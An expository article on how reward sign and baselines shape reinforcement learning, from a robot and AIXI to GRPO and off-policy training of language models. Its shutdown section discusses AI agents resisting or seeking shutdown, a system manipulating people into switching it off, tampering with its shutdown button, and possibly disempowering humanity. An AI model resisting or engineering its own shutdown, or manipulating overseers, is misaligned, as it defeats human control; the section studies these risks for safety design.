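The zero convention did obvious harm in a test on a real robot, a chain of five joints hanging from a bar. The robot had to swing as widely as possible with all its joints in step. All rewards were negative, and an episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. In three trials with the value after the end set to zero, the robot learned to trigger this failure as fast as possible. With the ordinary estimate, it kept failing and did not learn to use less current, which the reward did not measure. Only the underestimated value led to synchronised swinging.

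Time limits need separate treatment because they can stop an episode when the task itself has not ended. If the software also sets the value of future rewards to zero at a time limit, it penalises or rewards whatever state the agent is in when time runs out. Newer benchmark software distinguishes time limits from real endings, and Kobayashi did the same in the robot experiment.

### Death as a reward of zero

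The same implicit zero appears in the theory of idealised agents. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to reason about very capable agents.

AIXI models its environment with semimeasures, which resemble probability distributions except that the probabilities may add up to less than one. Suppose after a certain action, the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the only two possible observations. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions. They prove (Theorem 5) that an agent that maximises expected reward acts exactly as if it had a 0.1 chance of entering a permanent state with a reward of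 zero, even though nobody has specified a reward for death.

Theorems 7 and 8 concern a version of the agent that knows its environment from the start. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of zero. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a nonzero value, that value is positive, so the agent avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive has a negative value, so the agent chooses certain death whenever it can. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore makes death the best outcome instead of the worst.

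Both theorems are about certain death and rewards of a single sign. The reasoning extends to mixed rewards, where the agent chooses certain death only if all its other options have negative values. As in episodic tasks, the effect disappears if the designer adds an explicit death state and shifts its reward along with the others.

An agent that has to learn about its environment behaves less predictably, because it can't learn from its own death. Suppose it compares two hypotheses that are identical except that one includes a 10 per cent risk of death on every step and the other is safe. After the agent survives 20 steps, the odds of the risky hypothesis have fallen to 12 per cent of their starting value, even if that hypothesis is true. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated risk of death approaches zero along the path it takes. It may still believe that an action it has never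 tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents don't have this problem during training, because they restart after each episode and can learn from thousands of endings.

### Reward sign and shutdown

An agent that earns positive rewards for as long as it runs has a reason to resist being switched off. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that became capable enough to end its own operation would do so instead of making itself still more capable. They warn that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

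Goldstein and Robinson (2024) make a related proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They would give an AI system the single final goal of shutting down, then put an obstacle in its way. For example, developers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and give the system access once it has completed enough useful tasks. If the system learned to hack, it would use that ability to open the safe and shut itself down.

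They argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing, and that an agent can't overdo it. A system with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might keep using resources to make sure it had succeeded, while one that has shut down does nothing more. To train such a system, they suggest giving it a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button. The system might then learn to value pressing the button itself, and disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing. As a possible solution, they cite the finding by Martin and colleagues that negative rewards lead to shutdown-seeking without any button. But a system that loses reward on every step has no reason to do useful work unless the work reduces its losses or brings shutdown closer.

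Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that a shutdown-seeking system would manipulate people into switching it off, perhaps by behaving badly. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers could respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the system on but with too little computing power to do anything. The system would then reach full shutdown sooner by cooperating. If it found another way to shut down, developers could improve the obstacles and try again. They concede that this makes the system less useful. Developers could use shutdown-seeking systems only for testing and give the final product a different goal, but it would then have no tripwire.

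When Goldstein and Robinson posted a draft online, commenters raised further problems. One asked what shutdown would mean for a language model that runs as many copies and can modify or retrain itself, and doubted that a system trained to press a button in a simple grid world would look for one anywhere else. Goldstein and Robinson answered that developers can state the goal in plain English for agents built on language models, and that a system creating a successor would want it to seek shutdown, for the same reasons people do.

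Another commenter suggested that a system seeking permanent shutdown might first disempower humanity so that nobody could revive it. The published paper argues that trying this would be riskier for the system than shutting down, because people might stop it. That argument is weakest for a system powerful enough to expect to succeed.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that should shut down but also collects reward for steps towards shutdown. The paper points out that the system may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting this reward, which is another example of survival bias.

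A constant offset is a poor way to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. In the robot example, the return is 10 for every n if the reward per step is exactly 0.1. If the reward is slightly higher, the robot never finishes, and if it is slightly lower, the robot finishes as soon as it can. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that this difficulty is general. Agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button or to make them press it, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

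In later work, discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Cullen and colleagues (2026) have tried to train such agents in small grid worlds, where the agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. Their reward function compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could expect to collect in a game of the same length. It also encourages the agent to make every available length equally likely, so that it neither prolongs the game nor cuts it short.

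## Reinforcing right answers and penalising wrong ones in language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives the probability of each token in the vocabulary. For mathematics and programming problems, developers can use a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as comparing the final answer with a known solution or running a program's tests. The reward arrives once, after the last token, and is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

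When correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, training without a baseline reinforces the correct answers but doesn't directly penalise the wrong ones. Subtracting a baseline between 0 and 1 makes the value for wrong answers negative, so training penalises them too.

### The group average as the zero

The most common way to set this baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses the average reward across a group of answers to the same problem, called the group-mean baseline. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward, which equals the solve rate p, is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. The update applies an answer's advantage to every token in it.

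The eight advantages add up to zero, so if all eight answers begin with the same sentence, the updates to that sentence cancel. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, the shared sentence would get a total weight of +2, and with rewards of +1 and −1 it would get −4, even though it has no bearing on which answers are correct.

Adding a constant to both rewards changes none of these advantages. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so using rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 makes no difference either. For rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a correct answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

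| Solve rate | Correct, average subtracted | Wrong, average subtracted | Correct, GRPO | Wrong, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1/4 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1/2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7/8 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards and proposes Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the average. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Dr. GRPO gives a small rise in solve rate the same weight on every problem, whereas GRPO gives it a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the solve rate. This weight is 2 at a solve rate of one half and about 10 at 1 per cent.

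If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero under both methods, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### What one update does to the next token

In one example problem, a shop has 8 lamps, sells 3 and receives 4 more. The model can start correctly by subtracting 3 or adding 4, but multiplying is a mistake. The table shows how a single update changes the probability of each possible first word, with all other words grouped as one option. The update size is 1, much larger than in real training, to make the changes easy to see.

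| First word | Before | After rewarding "subtract" | After penalising "multiply" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "multiply" (wrong) | 50% | 28% | 32% |
| "subtract" (right) | 30% | 56% | 43% |
| "add" (right) | 15% | 12% | 19% |
| Anything else | 5% | 4% | 6% |

Rewarding "subtract" and penalising the mistake both make the mistake less likely. But the reward also makes "add" less likely, although "add" is equally correct, while the penalty makes both correct words more likely. Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, falls from 1.14 to 1.07 after the reward and rises to 1.20 after the penalty.

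This follows from the softmax update, which changes each unsampled token's preference in proportion to that token's probability. A penalty therefore raises the preferences of the most probable alternatives the most.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) attributes three benefits to this pattern. Penalties barely affect tokens the model is almost certain about, such as those that grammar requires, because the factor 1 − π is close to zero. They shift probability towards plausible alternatives, and they stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly, lacks these protections because it makes likely tokens less likely even when they are right.

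However, the sign of the reward alone doesn't determine whether entropy rises or falls. Rewarding "add", the less likely of the two correct words, would raise entropy to 1.23. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) likewise found that entropy rose during training when they gave more weight to unlikely tokens in correct answers, and fell when they gave more weight to unlikely tokens in wrong ones.

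### Training on only correct or only wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues studied the effects of positive and negative rewards separately. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight answers per problem. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1. One run updated the model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong answers. Neither run used a baseline, because subtracting the average from identical rewards would have made them all zero, leaving nothing to learn from.

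The main measure was Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows whether the model can still find a solution when given many attempts. The next table gives the 7B model's results in per cent. PPO and GRPO used both correct and wrong answers.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
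|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 43.3 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| Both, rewards scaled to 0.1 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 56.7 |

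Training a model only with penalties for wrong answers raised its Pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as PPO and GRPO did. At Pass@256, penalty-only training matched the base model on MATH and beat PPO and GRPO on both tests.

Rewards alone also raised Pass@1, but the model's answers became much less varied. Beyond k = 8, its Pass@k was lower than the base model's on MATH, AIME 2025 and AMC23, apart from near-ties on AIME at k = 64 and k = 128. On MATH, it was already lower at k = 4. Entropy dropped quickly with rewards alone and stayed close to the base model's level with penalties alone.

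The MATH results are the strongest evidence. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3 and 46.7 per cent is two problems. The comparison with PPO and GRPO is also imperfect, because those runs included a penalty for drifting from the original model and the single-sign runs did not.

The Qwen3-4B experiments tested whether training could recover the skill the model shows in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. With this mode switched off, training with penalties alone brought Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 per cent, compared with 93.9 for GRPO and 94.5 for the original model in thinking mode. Training with rewards alone did not improve the model and lowered Pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

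The last row of the table shows Zhu and colleagues' own method, which uses both right and wrong answers but multiplies the reward for right ones by 0.1. It had the best or joint-best result on MATH for every k up to 64.

### Why the average update cannot explain the difference

All these training methods can be described by the baseline they use. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the model learns only from correct answers when the baseline is 0 and only from wrong ones when it is 1. Rewards of +0.1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of 0.91 and a learning rate 10 per cent higher.

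A constant baseline doesn't change the average update. If the answers come from the current model and every token has equal weight, rewarding only correct answers pushes the model in the same direction, on average, as penalising only wrong ones. The differences Zhu and colleagues found must therefore come from the individual updates, the optimiser that applies them or departures from these conditions. Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in bandit experiments, where agents settled quickly with low baselines and kept exploring with high ones.

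### When one sign alone fails

Tang and colleagues doubted that Zhu and colleagues' result would generalise, because it came from a simple training set and few models. They repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B-Base, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning. They trained each model for 300 steps and compared the single-sign runs with DAPO, a GRPO variant that uses both signs.

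Training with only one reward sign, positive or negative, improved only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and using both signs worked better. Penalties alone did no better than DAPO at Pass@32. On the distilled model, using either sign alone damaged performance.

The failures on Qwen3-8B-Base were more dramatic. With rewards alone, the answers kept getting shorter until the model guessed the result without reasoning. With penalties alone, the reward fluctuated without steady progress and the model eventually produced garbled text. Each penalty moves probability from likely tokens to less likely ones, and after enough updates some of that probability reaches tokens that make no sense in context.

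Tang and colleagues also varied the balance between rewards and penalties on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multiplying the advantages of either right or wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Training depended mainly on the ratio between the two multipliers, not on their absolute size. Validation results were best when rewards had half the weight of penalties.

Their evidence doesn't count against emphasising penalties in general. Zhu and colleagues' mixed method had a higher average score across five tests than both GRPO and DAPO on all three models. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it reached 45.3 per cent, compared with 42.5 for GRPO and 44.1 for DAPO.

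Tang and colleagues' own method, A3PO, reached 48.7 per cent on the same model. It starts by doubling the weight of unlikely tokens in correct answers and likely tokens in wrong ones, then gradually returns to equal weights. Without this return, the average over the three mathematics tests fell from 53.2 to 51.8 per cent.

### Which wrong answers deserve a large penalty

A wrong answer can contain a lot of correct reasoning. If it goes wrong only in its last few lines, a penalty on every token also weakens the steps it shares with correct answers. Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, studied how to limit this damage by making the size of rewards and penalties depend on the solve rate:

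correct answer: ((1 − p)/p)^β₊  wrong answer: −(p/(1 − p))^β₋

If the exponents β₊ and β₋ are both zero, every right answer gets +1 and every wrong answer gets −1. If both are 0.5, the formulas give GRPO's advantages. A larger β₊ increases the reward for rare successes on hard problems and reduces it for routine successes on easy ones. A larger β₋ weakens penalties for wrong answers on hard problems and strengthens them on easy ones.

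Gu and colleagues started from rewards of +1 and −1 and changed one exponent at a time. Raising β₊ to 0.5 kept entropy higher and reduced the share of problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. Raising β₋ to 0.5 lowered entropy. Each change improved accuracy. Qwen3-4B averaged 53.7 per cent on five mathematics tests with +1 and −1, 55.3 with only β₊ raised, 54.5 with only β₋ raised and 56.5 with both raised, which is GRPO.

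They conclude that some entropy is "productive", because it keeps alternative correct solutions available, and some is "noisy", because it comes from failed answers. An experiment that reversed the dependence on solve rate supports this distinction. Giving the largest penalties to failures on hard problems raised entropy but lowered accuracy, while giving the largest rewards to successes on easy problems lowered both.

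The best setting for Qwen3-4B was β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.4, with an average benchmark accuracy of 59.4 per cent. This was 2.9 points above GRPO but only 0.6 above the best competing method. The setting was chosen from a grid of values using that same average, and raising β₋ from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered the result to 56.6. The evidence for adjusting the two signs separately is therefore stronger than the evidence for these particular values.

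### Too much reward and too much penalty

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, isolated the balance between positive and negative advantages in Dr. GRPO by dividing the negative ones by a constant δ. At a solve rate of 0.25 and δ = 0.5, a correct answer still gets an advantage of +0.75, but a wrong one gets −0.5 instead of −0.25. Values of δ above 1 weaken the penalties, and as δ grows, the method approaches training on correct answers alone.

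In experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B on programming problems, too much reward made entropy collapse, while too much penalty inflated it. Too much penalty could also block learning, especially in smaller models, by undoing earlier supervised training.

Their explanation involves the thousands of tokens that never appear in a batch of answers. Every correct answer makes these tokens slightly less likely, and every wrong answer makes them slightly more likely. These effects cancel if the advantages add up to zero. If penalties dominate, each unsampled token still gets a small upward push in proportion to its probability.

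This push would be negligible under plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the typical size of its gradients. A tiny push that always has the same sign can then move a parameter about as far as a large one, so an excess of penalty raises the probability of all the irrelevant tokens together.

Decugis and colleagues found traces of this in the trained weights. In runs with unbalanced signs, more than 99.9 per cent of the vocabulary shared one direction in the main component of the change to the output layer, including Russian and Thai text, even though the model was training to write code. Their proof covers a simplified form of Adam and predicts the direction of the change in entropy but not its size.

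The right balance between rewards and penalties depends on the model. A small model's correct answers tend to follow a few fragile patterns, and repeated rewards make it rely on them more. Decugis and colleagues compared the model's internal states across answers and found that correct answers were 2.4 to 4.4 times as correlated as wrong ones. Their penalty-heavy runs therefore used δ = 0.3 or 0.5 for the 7B model but a milder 0.8 for a 32B model. They recommend starting with balanced rewards and penalties and strengthening the penalties only if entropy collapses.

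Their method, FADE, does this automatically. It keeps the signs balanced while entropy is above a target, typically half its initial value. If entropy falls 0.5 below the target, δ drops to 0.5 and the penalties double. FADE also shifts weight between easy and hard problems as the model improves. The next table shows the 7B model's results, in per cent, on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
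|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 42.3 | 52.2 |
| Balanced signs (Dr. GRPO) | 37.4 | 53.6 | 62.5 |
| Stronger penalties (δ = 0.5) | 35.7 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Balanced signs, more weight on hard problems | 40.3 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 58.0 | 68.2 |

Most of FADE's advantage over Dr. GRPO comes from giving more weight to hard problems, since the method in the fourth row achieves much of it with balanced signs. The gains were smaller for the 32B model, where FADE raised Pass@1 from 62.0 to 63.1 per cent and Pass@100 from 83.7 to 85.3 per cent.

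### Where the studies disagree

The clearest disagreement is about whether penalties preserve the diversity of a model's answers. Zhu and colleagues found that they did, and linked this to higher entropy. In Decugis and colleagues' experiments, higher entropy tended to go with less diverse answers, and keeping the penalties doubled throughout training lowered Pass@100.

The length of training may be part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declines noticeably when penalty-only training continues for hundreds of steps, a problem their mixed method didn't have. Decugis and colleagues trained their models for tens of thousands of steps, so small, consistent pushes on irrelevant tokens had far more time to accumulate.

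Training with rewards alone doesn't always narrow a model's range of answers either. Decugis and colleagues tested a method that rewards a correct answer only if it is the sole success in a group of eight, and never penalises anything. The trained model reached a Pass@100 of 61.1 per cent on the same programming test, compared with 52.2 per cent for the starting model.

The studies also recommend very different ways of treating hard problems. The next table shows the advantages that five methods give to a correct and a wrong answer, and the sum of the advantages over a group of eight.

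| Method | Solve rate 0.25: correct, wrong | Sum | Solve rate 0.75: correct, wrong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of +1 and −1, no baseline | +1, −1 | −4 | +1, −1 | +4 |
| GRPO | +1.73, −0.58 | 0 | +0.58, −1.73 | 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, mixed | +0.1, −1 | −5.8 | +0.1, −1 | −1.4 |
| Gu and colleagues, best setting | +2.69, −0.64 | +1.5 | +0.37, −1.55 | −0.9 |
| Decugis and colleagues, δ = 0.5 | +0.75, −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.25, −1.5 | −1.5 |

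On a problem with a solve rate of 0.25, Zhu and colleagues' method gives a wrong answer ten times the weight of a correct one, while Gu and colleagues' best setting gives a correct answer about four times the weight of a wrong one. Both methods beat GRPO in their developers' experiments. No study here compares the two under the same conditions, so it is unclear which is better for hard problems.

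### Why wrong answers can get longer

Language models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning proceeds. Some of this growth may come from how the update handles rewards and penalties, though developers have commonly taken it as a sign of more careful reasoning.

GRPO in its original form divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so longer wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.25 gets a penalty of 0.0025 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00025 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Correct answers get more reward per token when they are short. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified this bias and found the same division in several popular open-source versions of PPO.

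Dr. GRPO removes it by dividing by a constant instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends this change if answers keep getting longer while accuracy does not change. Decugis and colleagues point out a small side effect. If one correct answer has 200 tokens and three wrong answers have 300 each, the rewards summed over all tokens come to 0.75 × 200 = 150 and the penalties to 3 × 0.25 × 300 = 225, so the two no longer balance.

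Two small comparisons fit the idea that penalties lengthen answers. In *RL in Name Only* (2025), a model trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. *R²PO* (2026) reports that GRPO lengthened the average wrong answer from 281 to 295 tokens on 100 school-level mathematics problems, while correct answers stayed at about 212. Tang and colleagues also found that rewards alone shortened answers and penalties alone lengthened them.

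In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) agree that penalties encourage longer answers, but argue that dividing by length isn't enough to explain this, because a longer answer also adds more terms to the sum being divided. They attribute the effect instead to the token that ends an answer. A penalty makes this token less likely at the point where the model stopped, so the model tends to keep writing, while a reward makes stopping there more likely. This would still happen in Dr. GRPO.

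For PPO, they derive an approximate formula for the average loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

average loss ≈ −R/(T(1 − λ))

R is the final reward minus the model's value estimate just before the end, T is the number of tokens, and λ, usually 0.95, controls how far back credit for the reward extends. If R is −0.5, the loss is about 0.01 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. If R is positive, a shorter answer gives a lower loss.

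To test this, they trained a 1.5B model with PPO on four olympiad problems it had never solved, so every answer earned −0.5. During training, the answers grew longer and the loss fell. The formula predicts a lower loss for longer answers whatever makes them longer, so the correlation is only weak evidence about why they grew. The theory also assumes that the value estimate doesn't cancel the reward. A perfect estimate would be −0.5 at every token, which would make R zero and remove the effect.

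Longer answers are often worse. Fatemi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 3,204 tokens for correct answers on the MATH500 test and 10,436 for wrong ones. This doesn't prove that length causes errors, because hard problems lead to both long answers and errors.

Their remedy is a second phase of training on problems the model solves at least occasionally, so that it receives some positive rewards and learns to be concise. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) instead changes the reward, scoring shorter correct answers to easy problems higher than longer ones. This substantially shortened answers with little loss of accuracy.

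### When the model has no good alternative

A penalty lowers the probability of a wrong answer but does not show which answer is right. With two actions this hardly matters, because any probability the worse action loses must go to the better one. But a language model's vocabulary can contain more than 150,000 tokens, and the probability a penalised token loses goes mainly to the alternatives the model already favours.

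Suppose the correct next token has a probability of one in a million. In an update of size 1, penalising a wrong token raises the preference for the correct one by a millionth, while other wrong tokens that are more probable gain much more. Rewarding the correct token would raise the preference for it by almost 1, but the model would need about a million attempts, on average, to sample it once.

Penalties also do little to remove a confident mistake, for the same reason that stray penalties do little harm to correct grammar. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 98 per cent, the same penalty lowers it only to about 97.9 per cent.

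In GRPO, the reward has no effect on training when every sampled answer is wrong, because all the advantages are zero. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on problems it could not solve, the reward never rose above zero. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model still affected training, and the length of the shortest answers collapsed.

Removing the baseline would restore the penalties, but penalties can only redistribute probability among answers the model might already give. Zhu and colleagues likewise describe penalty-only training as refining existing knowledge, and they recommend their mixed method for models that are already strong, such as the Qwen models they tested. For problems the model cannot solve, developers need another source of correct steps, such as worked solutions, or easier problems that the model sometimes solves.

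## Why the baseline matters more when data come from another policy

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the actions come from the policy being trained. Developers often break this condition because generating answers with a language model is slow. They reuse one batch of answers for many updates, or let an older copy of the model generate answers while the current one trains. In this off-policy setting, the baseline affects the average update and can change which answers the model learns to prefer.

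### Where the proof fails

Let π be the policy being trained and μ (mu) the sampler, the policy that draws the actions. Adding a constant c to every advantage is the same as lowering the baseline by c. It adds the following term to the average update (leaving out the learning rate):

c Σ μ(a) ∇ ln π(a)

This is zero when μ and π are the same, as in the usual proof, but the terms no longer cancel when they differ. With a softmax policy, the preference for action a changes by c(μ(a) − π(a)) on average, so a positive c favours actions that μ chooses more often than π does.

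The same term is the gradient of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(μ‖π) = Σ μ(a) ln(μ(a)/π(a))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With μ held fixed, its gradient is −Σ μ(a) ∇ ln π(a), so the extra term equals −c∇KL(μ‖π). A positive c therefore pulls the policy towards the sampler by reducing the divergence, while a negative c pushes it away.

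Suppose a policy chooses tokens A, B and C with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The sampler never chooses C, and it chooses A and B in the same 2:1 ratio as the policy. All three tokens are equally good, so there is nothing to learn. The next table shows the policy after one average update of size 1.

| | Policy | Sampler | After c = +1 | After c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 66.7% | 61.6% | 58.3% |
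| B | 30% | 33.3% | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| KL divergence from the sampler | 0.105 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.122 |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

In on-policy training with c = +1, the preference for C would rise by 0.9 on the 10 per cent of draws that select it and fall by 0.1 on the other 90 per cent, so the average change would be zero. Here the sampler never draws C, so the preference for C only falls.

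The standard remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each update by π(a)/μ(a). Actions that the sampler draws more often than the policy would count for less, and the constant's contribution averages to zero again. This requires a sampler that can draw every action the policy might take, which the one in the example cannot. The ratios can also become very large, especially for a whole answer, where the ratio is a product over thousands of tokens. Developers therefore usually cap the ratios, and Han and Hu show that capping makes the average update depend on the baseline again.

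### Lowering the baseline for old data

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) left out importance sampling and varied only the baseline b. They expected a low baseline to work best off-policy, because a model has little to learn from another model's mistakes if it is unlikely to make them itself.

Their first theorem describes where training ends if the sampler stays fixed, each answer has its own softmax preference and every update equals its average. Let V_μ be the sampler's average reward. If b is below V_μ, the final probability of answer y is

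π*(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − b) − τ)/(V_μ − b)

where the constant τ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer survives only if μ(y)(r(y) − b) is above τ, so training can eliminate a good answer that the sampler rarely writes.

Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the sampler produces them 10, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, so the average reward is 0.52. The next table shows the formula's results for four baselines. The last column gives the number of training rounds until the best answer's probability passes 99 per cent, if the policy trained in each round becomes the sampler for the next.

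| Baseline | Final probabilities (rewards 1, 0.7, 0) | Average reward | Rounds to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13%, 67%, 20% | 0.60 | 40 |
| 0 | 19%, 81%, 0% | 0.76 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 11%, 89%, 0% | 0.73 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.70 | Never |

A second theorem guarantees that a round of training with a baseline below V_μ never lowers the average reward. A very low baseline keeps all three answers but slows progress. Raising it speeds up progress, but at 0.4 or above the best answer disappears in the first round and cannot return.

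If the baseline equals V_μ, the policy normally ends up always giving the same answer, here the one worth 0.7. If the baseline is above V_μ, the final policy depends on the starting policy and can be worse than the sampler. With a baseline of 1, the policy can end up always giving any one of the three answers, including the one worth 0.

Arnal and colleagues' simulation with 100 actions showed the same abrupt change. The sampler's average reward was about 0.54. The final policy kept many actions when the baseline was below this average, but only one when the baseline was at or above it. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps each, the runs with high baselines never recovered. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 also led to worse final policies than baselines of 0.5 or less.

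They then trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Right answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1. An older copy of the model, updated only every 250 training steps, wrote the answers. The baseline was the group average plus a constant. Training accuracy tended to improve as this constant rose towards zero, but it eventually collapsed when the constant was zero or above. All seven runs of Llama 8B with a constant of zero collapsed, while training stayed stable with a constant of −0.1.

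The change needed for stability was therefore small. At a solve rate of one quarter, a constant of −0.1 changes the advantages from +1.5 and −0.5 to +1.6 and −0.4.

The method also learned faster than GRPO on this old data and reached higher accuracy, though Arnal and colleagues say the comparison needs more testing. In a later comparison, reported in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), the method averaged 48.4 per cent on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.4 for GRPO, but did worse than GRPO on the three competition tests, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25.

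*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets REINFORCE with the lower baseline as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that encourages the model to imitate an older version of itself. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), this term keeps the model close to answers that the data cover, where its reward estimates are more reliable.

### Weakening penalties for old mistakes

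Penalties are riskier with old data. In on-policy training, they stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, but a fixed dataset keeps repeating the same wrong answer, so the model's preference for it can fall without limit.

In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out that a baseline can guarantee stability only if it is as low as the lowest reward. No answer then gets a penalty, and the model can't learn from its mistakes. Their method, TOPR, instead multiplies the penalty for each wrong answer by π/μ, capped at 1. If a wrong answer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being written by the sampler and has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the current model, its penalty shrinks to a tenth. Right answers keep their full weight, so the model can recover one it has become unlikely to write.

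The TOPR experiments trained Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of answers to school mathematics problems. Ordinary REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end of training most of the model's answers were malformed. PPO stopped improving the model once it had moved away from the policy that had generated the answers. TOPR kept improving it, and did substantially better than training on correct answers alone.

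Le Roux and colleagues also used the baseline to adjust the relative weight of right and wrong answers. With rewards of +1 and −1, a right answer has a weight of 1 − b and a wrong one has a weight of 1 + b, before tapering. TOPR worked best when right answers had 10 to 20 per cent of the total weight, whether they made up 10 or 50 per cent of the dataset.

A baseline equal to the average reward gives right and wrong answers equal total weight. Le Roux and colleagues' result therefore favours a baseline above the average, between 0.6 and 0.8 if half the answers are right. In Arnal and colleagues' experiments, baselines that high led to collapse. The results probably differ because tapering makes strong penalties much less dangerous.

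### When the sampler is almost a copy of the model

Even if developers generate new answers for every update, the sampler may not match the policy exactly. Developers typically use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities. The difference grows if the generation program stores numbers at lower precision to save time and memory.

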